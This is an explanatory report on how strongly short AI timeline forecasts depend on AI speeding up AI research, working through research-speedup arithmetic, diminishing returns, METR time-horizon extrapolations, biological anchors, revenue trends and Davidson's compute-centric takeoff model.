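# How much short AI timelines depend on AI speeding up AI research

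## How an AI research speedup brings a forecast date forward

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or matching human experts at most intellectual work. Forecasters produce timelines by surveying researchers, extending trends in test scores, or running a mathematical model of what drives progress. Many forecasts that put these milestones only a few years away assume that AI will speed up AI research. Forecasters can measure how much that assumption changes a date by rerunning the same model with a smaller speedup or none.

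AI systems improve mainly because companies train them with more computing power (compute) and get more ability out of each unit of compute through better software, meaning algorithms, training data and code. Most of the forecasts concentrate on software. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why in *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the documents behind the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress. A company can train its next model with a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

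### The research feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge a company's effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Software progress adds to this workforce because a more efficient model is cheaper to run, so the company can run more copies, and a more capable model does better work in each copy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in the standard growth models a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain exponential growth.

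Feedback loops like this are common. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, yet nobody expects chips to improve without limit in a matter of months. The strength of the loop matters, and Chan and colleagues list four frictions that weaken it: gains that get harder to find, limits on compute and data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the matter in advance.

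AI can bring a forecast date forward by speeding up AI research, even if the acceleration never becomes self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the case in which AI alone makes progress accelerate, with no growth in staff or chips. By the paper's rough calibration, this would require each one-point gain on a combined index of AI benchmarks to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and the recent figure is around 9%. Below that threshold, AI help still shortens the wait for a milestone, and most timelines need only this weaker effect, at least until AI does all the coding.

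### Coding uplift and research speedup

The central quantity in these forecasts is the research speedup, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. Some forecasters call it the progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the same company, one that uses AI in its research and one that does not, where neither can add much compute. If the version without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the research speedup is 5.

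Much of the evidence from inside AI companies is about the coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help. The coding uplift is larger than the research speedup because coding is only part of research. People also have to come up with hypotheses, choose which experiments to run and make sense of the results, and the experiments themselves take hours or weeks of chip time. If AI does a fraction f of the work in no time and people must still do the rest, the work as a whole gets done 1/(1 − f) times faster, a relation known in computer science as Amdahl's law. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this formula for research labour in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), so automating half the tasks doubles what the staff get done, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply similar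 reasoning to an AI that speeds up coding about a hundredfold, and estimate that it would speed up research only about fivefold.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, works through a more recent case (Kwa 2026). The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard production function from economics, output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. Research output per person then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. But research also needs experiment compute, the computing power for trying out ideas, which writing more code does not increase. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, the eightfold rise in code speeds up research by a factor of only 2.83^0.55,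 or about 1.77.

Each step in this chain rests on a guess, and the errors could go either way. AI may write more lines for the same functionality. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's figure for output per person to around 2. If AI also makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times faster, the original figure rises to 3.22 instead.

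Other statistics measure a research speedup even less directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that a share of lines is hard to convert into a speed. It also distinguishes a company whose employees all work four times faster from one with four times as many employees. The first gains much more, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and wait for one another.

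### Effective compute and the pace of overall progress

AI progress comes from both better software and more compute, so doubling the pace of software research less than doubles the pace of AI progress, because compute keeps growing at the same rate as before. Forecasters combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. An algorithm that reaches the same ability with a third of the compute raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of chips.

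Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and that software efficiency grows at rates mostly between three and ten times a year. As a rough example, if compute grows 4.5 times a year and software efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. If software research then went twice as fast, one year would bring two years' worth of software gains (3 × 3 = 9), and effective compute would grow 40.5 times a year. Progress in AI ability follows the logarithm of effective compute fairly closely, so it would be only 42% faster, and twelve months would bring about 17 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

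In general, if software accounts for a share s of progress and the research speedup is m, overall progress runs at

v = (1 − s) + s·m

times the pace it would have with human researchers alone. The growth rates above put s between about 0.4 and 0.6, depending on which estimate of software progress one believes. With s at one half, the formula becomes v = (1 + m)/2, and a research speedup of 2 means that AI progresses 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research prefers a share of two thirds. On its numbers, employees who work four times faster give a research speedup of about 2.15 and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

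In the formula, AI does not affect how fast compute grows. This is a simplification, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This feedback loop is slower than the one through AI research, and most timeline models leave it out.

### From pace to date

Suppose that a milestone lies P months away at the human-only pace, meaning the pace that progress would keep up if AI gave no help. Let p stand for how many of those months' worth of progress lie behind us at a given moment, and v(p) for the pace at that point. A month's worth of progress takes 1/v months on the calendar, so the total wait is

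T = ∫ dp / v(p), taken from p = 0 to p = P.

This example assumes a gap of 60 months, with software accounting for half of progress. The research speedup, m, is 1.1 today. As the gap closes, m − 1 grows exponentially with progress, from 0.1 to its final value. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published forecast.

| Research speedup | Speedup halfway through the gap | Calendar time to the milestone |
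|---|---|---|
| Removed (1 throughout) | 1 | 60 months |
| Frozen at 1.1 | 1.1 | 57 months |
| Rises to 2 | 1.32 | 51 months |
| Rises to 4 | 1.55 | 45 months |
| Rises to 8.5 | 1.87 | 39 months |
| Rises to 40 | 2.97 | 30 months |

An AI that makes research 8.5 times faster at the end of the period shortens the wait by only about a third, because the speedup is largest near the end, when little of the gap remains. In this case, closing the first half of the gap takes nearly 26 of the 39 months. The last quarter takes less than five months, so even instantaneous progress there would bring the date forward by less than that.

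The speedup in the early and middle years affects the wait more than the final speedup does. If m itself grows exponentially, rather than m − 1, with the same endpoints of 1.1 and 8.5, the speedup halfway through is 3.06 instead of 1.87, and the wait falls from 39 months to about 31. The path that ends at 40 gives nearly the same wait, because its speedup is also close to 3 at the halfway point.

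Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) meant to use the lower path in *Timelines Forecast*, another of the AI 2027 documents, but a bug in their code gave them the higher one. They estimate that the bug shifted one of their median dates by about nine months. The middle of the path is also the part forecasters have the least evidence about. They can try to measure today's speedup and can reason about what a fully automated coder would do, but for the years in between they mostly choose a curve.

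### Diminishing returns to research

The integral above assumes that a speedup of 2 doubles the growth of software for as long as the speedup lasts. Research in most fields does not work that way, because the easier discoveries come first. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily.

A common way to write this down, which METR uses in its simple model, is

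dS/dt = R · S^(1 − β),

where S is software efficiency, R is research effort (the combined contribution of labour and compute), and β sets how quickly further gains become harder. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, R/S^β. If β were zero, constant effort would produce constant exponential growth. With β above zero, every improvement in S lowers the growth rate that a given effort can sustain, and effort has to keep rising just to hold growth steady. METR takes β to lie between 0.3 and 1. At β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency requires a doubling of research effort if growth is to stay where it was.

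Now suppose that software efficiency triples every year with human researchers alone, which at β = 1 means that their research effort also triples every year. AI then permanently doubles research effort. Software growth doubles at first, but the faster progress also makes further gains harder sooner. Under the equation, growth is only 20% above its old rate after one year and 6% above it after two. Software ends up twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, a lasting lead of between seven and eight months at this rate of growth. More generally, a lasting speedup of 2 brings software progress forward by the time that research effort would have taken to double anyway.

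This makes a large difference to the date. In the simple integral, a speedup that jumps to 2 and stays there cuts the 60-month wait to 40 months. With the same speedup, and compute still supplying half of progress, the equation above gives a wait of about 56 months if β is 1 and about 50 months if β is 0.3. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, acknowledges in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it had made the simpler assumption in its earlier timelines model without noticing.

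Under diminishing returns, a speedup has to keep growing to keep progress above its old rate. The research feedback loop might make it grow, since better software raises R. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that once AI automates AI research, the loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Growth accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles, and fades if it doubles less than once. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty ranges for two of the three extend below one. The estimates also apply only to full automation. While people still have to do some of the work, they increasingly limit its speed, and the loop is weaker than these estimates imply.

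### Three baselines

Saying how much a forecast depends on the speedup requires a comparison, and discussions of timelines often mix up three different ones.

Removing the speedup means assuming that AI contributes nothing to research at any point, including today. This measures everything that AI assistance adds to a forecast. Freezing the speedup means assuming that AI keeps helping exactly as much as it does now. This isolates the part of the forecast that depends on AI becoming a better researcher than it already is, which is usually the part in dispute. Trend continuation instead extends an observed rate of progress unchanged, without explaining what causes it. The best-known example uses the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes with a stated success rate such as 50%. Extending a line through past measurements gives the date when the time horizon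 would reach a month or a year.

Few modellers expect the other inputs to AI progress to keep growing at their recent rates for ever, so their forecasts without the speedup would be slower than the trend continuation that people tend to use as that forecast. AI companies have been multiplying their staff and chips at a rate that runs into limits of money, electricity and manufacturing. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research group Epoch AI, adds that larger investments take longer to complete. A company can rent a small number of chips immediately, but it needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. In METR's simple model, human labour doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10% a year afterwards, while compute growth drops from 2.6 times a year to 2 times in 2030 and keeps falling.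 At the midpoints of METR's parameter ranges, the growth rate of research effort without any help from AI falls by almost two fifths between 2029 and 2030.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from the fact that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Using a model in which algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, they derive that the growth of time horizon must be proportional to the growth of compute, so slower compute growth would mean slower growth in time horizon.

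In a model driven by labour and compute, removing the speedup can put progress well below the trend. To estimate the gap in the 60-month example, we can assume that the slowdown in staff and chips halves the underlying pace of progress after 36 months and that everything else stays the same.

| Run | Inputs keep growing at today's rate | Inputs slow after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup removed | 60 months | 84 months |
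| Speedup frozen at 1.1 | 57 months | 78 months |
| Trend continuation from today's pace | 57 months | 57 months |
| Speedup rises to 8.5 | 39 months | 42 months |

With slowing inputs, the last row puts the milestone 15 months earlier than the trend and 42 months earlier than the run in which AI gives no help. Both differences are correct, but the comparison with the trend leaves out part of the speedup's effect. In such a model, some of the speedup makes up for the slowdown in everything else, and a straight-line trend doesn't include that slowdown.

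The frozen run, which holds AI's speedup of research at today's level, also depends on how large that speedup is. At 1.1, the result is almost the same as with no speedup. At 1.77, the figure Kwa derives from Anthropic's code output, the simple integral with steady inputs gives 43 months instead of 57. A forecaster who accepts 1.77 can therefore reach a fairly early date without assuming that AI will ever help more than it does now.

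## Forecasts that leave the feedback out

Several well-known forecasts don't assume that AI speeds up its own development. If short timelines came only from that assumption, these forecasts should give distant dates. They extend a trend in test results, computing power or revenue to the date when it crosses a threshold. The most influential is METR's extrapolation of time horizons, which the AI Futures Project also builds into its own model.

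### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks to measure time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One task of just under an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks. Each task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate.

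Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each model has its own fitted h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and with that β a model still has a 12% chance of completing a task ten times longer than its 50% horizon.

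A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up.

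### METR's extrapolation in March 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured models from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizons grew almost exponentially, doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. The newest models were above the trend, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024, though the evidence for that was only seven models. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

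Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using the faster trend since 2024 moved the estimate to around 2027.

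The calculation does not account for AI doing AI research. Kwa and colleagues listed automated research among the things that could later steepen the trend, and said that most of their uncertainty came from such changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

### The same extrapolation from late 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January it had moved to a larger set, which lowered its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% (METR, 2026). These changes made the trend steeper. Even with the larger set, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026). In May, METR began to warn that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

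METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, in this update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

These two figures are enough to redo the extrapolation. If today's horizon is h, the required horizon is H and the doubling time is D, the wait is

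T = D · log₂(H/h).

Starting from a 40-hour work week, a month-long horizon is about 2.1 doublings away, a one-year horizon (2,000 hours) 5.6, and a ten-year horizon 9.0. The table counts from METR's November update. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, which came before the update, would make the dates in the last two columns slightly earlier.

| Required 50% horizon | METR's 2019–2025 line | From a work week in November 2026, doubling every 207 days | From a work week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months |
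|---|---|---|---|
| One month | mid-2029 | January 2028 | mid-2027 |
| One year | mid-2031 | early 2030 | mid-2028 |
| Ten years | mid-2033 | end of 2031 | mid-2029 |

METR projected only the first date, mid-2029 for a one-month horizon. The others are calculated from the published horizons and doubling times. By November 2026, models were about a year and a half ahead of METR's 2025 trend line. At the recent rate, they would reach a ten-year horizon around when METR had expected a one-month horizon.

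The date shifts by about two years at the recent rate, and by almost four at the older one, depending on the horizon required. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds another 2.3 doublings, which take eight months at the recent rate and sixteen at the older one. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a programmer or a researcher. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could stand in for a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole project alone. METR had no answer because none of its tasks involved interacting with a human. Nobody can time people on a large set of ten-year tasks, so the bottom row of the table will remain an extrapolation.

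Errors in the horizons themselves have a fairly small effect on the forecasts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress.

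A more awkward result for the extrapolation is that doublings are not all equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, where METR assumes a straight line on the logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line drawn through that range overstates progress, because some of the doublings took little improvement. Outside the range, METR's assumption holds up fairly well.

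### Biological anchors

Before forecasters had a trend in time horizons to extend, they often reasoned from hardware. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg compared computers with the human brain in operations per second. As the AI Futures Project recounts, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised that to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

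Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than to run one. Her lowest anchor was the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs in its first thirty years, assuming about 10^15 per second. The highest, around 10^41, was her estimate of all the computation animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. For the anchors in between, she estimated how much training data a neural network of roughly brain-like size would need. She weighted the anchors by plausibility, then estimated when a developer could afford that much training, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was 2050.

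The report already uses effective compute, but it assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on time. In its model, the compute needed for a given result halves about every two to three years, and AI that can do most of a researcher's job in 2045 doesn't change that rate.

The assumed rate of progress explains the forecast's late date at least as well as the missing feedback does. If the training requirement halves every two and a half years, as the forecast assumed, it falls tenfold in about eight years. If it falls threefold each year, which is near the low end of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the same drop takes about two years. Using the faster rate in Cotra's framework would make its date much earlier, even without research automation.

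Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, but by March she had called this much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of one work week matches that 80th percentile. In her most recent statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. The 2020 framework could not produce such a date, because it has no way for acceleration to compound.

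### Revenue

A cruder method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies until it amounts to most of the world economy. The AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, starting from annual revenue of about $20 billion for the leading companies and growth of 4.1 times a year. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold and reach $100 trillion in about six years (ln 5,000 / ln 4.1), around the end of 2031.

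The threshold has a fairly small effect. At the same growth rate, revenue would pass $10 trillion in the spring of 2030. The growth rate matters far more. Revenue would reach $100 trillion in the autumn of 2033 if it tripled every year, and in 2038 if it only doubled. The AI Futures Project points out that every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off. It still gives the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, so the usual limit on the size of a market might not apply.

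The last year of the extrapolation is the hardest to believe. Revenue would have to rise from about $24 trillion to $100 trillion in twelve months, and customers could pay that much only if AI had already transformed the economy. The method is more useful for showing that AI sales cannot keep growing this fast for many more years unless AI transforms the economy. It is less useful for predicting when the slowdown or transformation would happen.

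### Whether an early date needs the feedback

Of these forecasts, only biological anchors gives a date well after the early 2030s, and later estimates of the rate of software progress are many times higher than the one it uses. METR's 2025 trend line reaches a one-year time horizon in mid-2031, and AI contributed little to research during most of the years the line is fitted to. So a forecaster can expect very capable AI around 2030 without counting on AI to speed up research.

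The dates in the table's last column are less useful for this test because the observed trend already includes some AI help. The recent speedup may also have come from companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026 that puts the recent growth at tenfold a year, predicts a return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, since companies can make that shift only once. Evidence from Epoch AI fits this explanation. The three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. If the essay is right, the 207-day column may be the better guide to the next few years.

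Slower growth in chips could delay the dates further. Suppose compute growth halves at the start of 2030 and, in line with Whitfill and colleagues' result, the growth of time horizons halves too. If horizons double every 207 days until then, models reach a ten-year horizon in December 2033 instead of at the end of 2031. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models reach it before the slowdown begins, so the date does not change.

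Doublings could also become easier or harder as horizons grow, for reasons unrelated to automated research. METR's January note gives an argument for easier ones. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become superexponential if such an AI is ever to arrive. If the next doubling takes 207 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, models reach a ten-year horizon in May 2030. If each takes 10% longer instead, they reach it in July 2034. These rates are illustrative, and METR says there is little data on the true one. The four-year gap is as large as many of the effects people attribute to research feedback.

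### Clean tasks and real work

The main objection to these early dates is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. The instructions are complete, a program scores most of the results, and no task depends on colleagues or on knowledge of a company's history. A real project usually differs in at least one of these ways.

How much this delays the date depends on whether AI performance on real work trails benchmark performance by a fixed factor or improves at a slower rate. If real work is ten times harder than a benchmark task of the same length, the delay stays at 3.3 doublings. If performance on real work improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing, and the benchmark trend eventually has little bearing on when AI could do a job.

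Kwa and colleagues found mostly the first kind of lag in 2025. They scored their longer tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. In another test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues in METR's software as its maintainers did, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. On that evidence, a 40-hour horizon covers work that an insider would finish in two to eight hours. Correcting for this would delay each date by 8 to 15 months at the recent rate, or by 16 to 28 months at the older one.

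The evidence from late 2026 is less reassuring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he estimated from the same models' general benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a little over five doublings, which would move the table's date for a one-year horizon from mid-2028 to early 2030 at the recent rate, and from early 2030 to about the start of 2033 at the older one.

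Those later dates assume that the gap stays the same. Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations would predict. This evidence covers only five months at one company, but if the difference in growth persists, no fixed correction to METR's trend line will give the right date for real work.

Tests of judgment suggest the same, although they do not yet give a trend. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the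 organisation's standard for employees on tasks from its own work. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so weak judgment would also limit how much AI can speed that research up. A forecaster who pushes METR's dates back because of weak judgment should also assume a smaller research speedup in any model that includes one.

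## Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

Cotra's 2020 forecast, Biological anchors, did not model AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required and added this feedback. His Full Takeoff Model simulates AI research, chip research and the world economy together, with AI taking over more of the work in all three as it improves. Davidson also ran a version in which AI does none of this work, which gives a fairly direct measure of the feedback's effect. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the model.

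### The compute requirement and the gap

The model's end point is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that firms could profitably hand the tasks to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. There must also be enough chips to run enough copies to replace the people. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned for it in 2020. Forecasters often call this milestone AGI (artificial general intelligence), but *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version, reserves that term for AI that can do every task, whether or not there are chips to run it everywhere.

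Davidson's central assumption is that training such an AI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 operations. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10^24. The framework treats better algorithms as raising effective compute, not as lowering the requirement.

AI starts to help substantially at a second threshold, when it can automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson assumes that this takes 10^32 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of effective compute, 10,000 times less than full automation. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap and defines takeoff as the time it takes to cross it. This takeoff starts and ends earlier than the one in most later models, which runs from automated coding or research to superintelligence.

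Davidson acknowledges that his evidence for the size of the gap is loose. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Brain comparisons suggest a much smaller number. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. A very speculative extrapolation to a brain ten times larger gives 120 extra points, which might be enough to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Davidson settles on a factor of 10,000 but finds anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

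The model's code spaces the remaining thresholds around these two. At the central values, AI can automate 5% of tasks at about 4 × 10^30 operations, 10% at 1.4 × 10^31 and 50% at 5 × 10^33. The thresholds for tasks in AI and chip research are slightly lower, so AI automates research sooner than the rest of the economy.

If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because the 20% threshold is lower and AI begins to help earlier. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's January 2023 post on the draft report, estimates that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years.

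### From automated tasks to faster research

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each, output depends on many tasks, and a parameter ρ governs how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, the output of cognitive work rises by a factor between

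1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

The lower figure applies when AI only matches what people used to produce on each automated task, and those people move to the remaining tasks. The upper figure applies when AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The last column of the table uses the same formula with a ρ of −1, which means that tasks substitute for each other less well.

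| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain, ρ = −0.5 | Largest gain, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 16 |

If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the largest gain would shrink to equal the smallest, as in Amdahl's law. The choice of ρ hardly affects the largest gain when AI does a fifth of the work, but changes it fourfold when AI does three quarters.

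Davidson expected that by the time AI could automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, speeding up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Kwa estimated a factor of 1.77 from Anthropic's code output in 2026. AI is still far from automating 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, so if Kwa's estimate is roughly right, the automation of AI research is further ahead of automation in the rest of the economy than Davidson expected.

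Research effort then turns into better technology through the equation

S = k · Q^r,

where S is the efficiency of software, Q is all the research effort to date, k is a constant and r is the number of times S doubles when Q doubles. Davidson fits r to historical data and gets about 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware, where S is computing power per dollar. If cumulative software research grows by 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year, which doubles it every 2.2 years. This is the same relation as the equation for diminishing returns used by METR, with β equal to 1/r, so Davidson's estimates correspond to a β of 0.8 for software and 0.2 for hardware.

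Because r is above 1 for software, software progress alone could keep research accelerating once AI does all of the research. Davidson thinks this is more likely than not, and expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI. But r is only slightly above 1, and physical inputs limit the acceleration. In hardware research, unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment would speed up progress about a hundredfold and no further. In software research, the corresponding physical input is compute for experiments.

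### Growing investment

In Davidson's model, investment would rise even if AI did no research. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. Human labour in software research then grows 25% a year instead of 20%, and spending on hardware research grows 17% instead of about 4%. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles every three years.

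Most of the change after the wake-up therefore comes through chips. Software research was already growing quickly in 2023, and the model adds only five percentage points to its growth rate.

These growth rates are guesses based on cases such as wartime munitions production and American defence research after the Second World War. Davidson doesn't model whether the investments would be profitable, and calls his assumptions about them "hacky". A company that cannot capture enough of the value it creates might spend far less than the model projects.

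### Takeoff with and without AI's help

Davidson first estimates takeoff by hand. Growing investment, better chips and better software initially multiply the effective compute of the largest training run by about 5 a year, then by about 2.5 a year once the share of chips used in that run reaches its cap. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute takes about eight years at the average rate. The full simulation adds bottlenecks and gives about 12 years if AI contributes nothing, or about five if AI takes over tasks in research and in the economy.

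AI's help thus makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast. Davidson published no date for full automation without that help, but the two takeoff lengths imply one. His best-guess run reaches full automation in 2044, which puts 20% automation around 2039. A twelve-year takeoff from then would end in 2051, so AI's help would bring full automation forward by about seven years, a quarter of the 28-year wait from 2023. This slightly understates the effect, because AI does some research before it reaches the 20% threshold. Davidson also published no run with AI's contribution frozen at its 2023 level, but that contribution was so small that the date would presumably be close to 2051 as well.

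Davidson's comparison with biological anchors gives a similar answer. The runs below use the same compute requirement in both models.

| Operations to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Effective FLOP gap | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10,000 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 1,000,000 | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI's help before AGI and about two to faster growth in spending on training. Other changes to the model push the date later, so the parts don't add up to the totals in the table. The third column gives dates for a somewhat easier milestone, transformative AI, so comparing dates for the same milestone would show larger differences.

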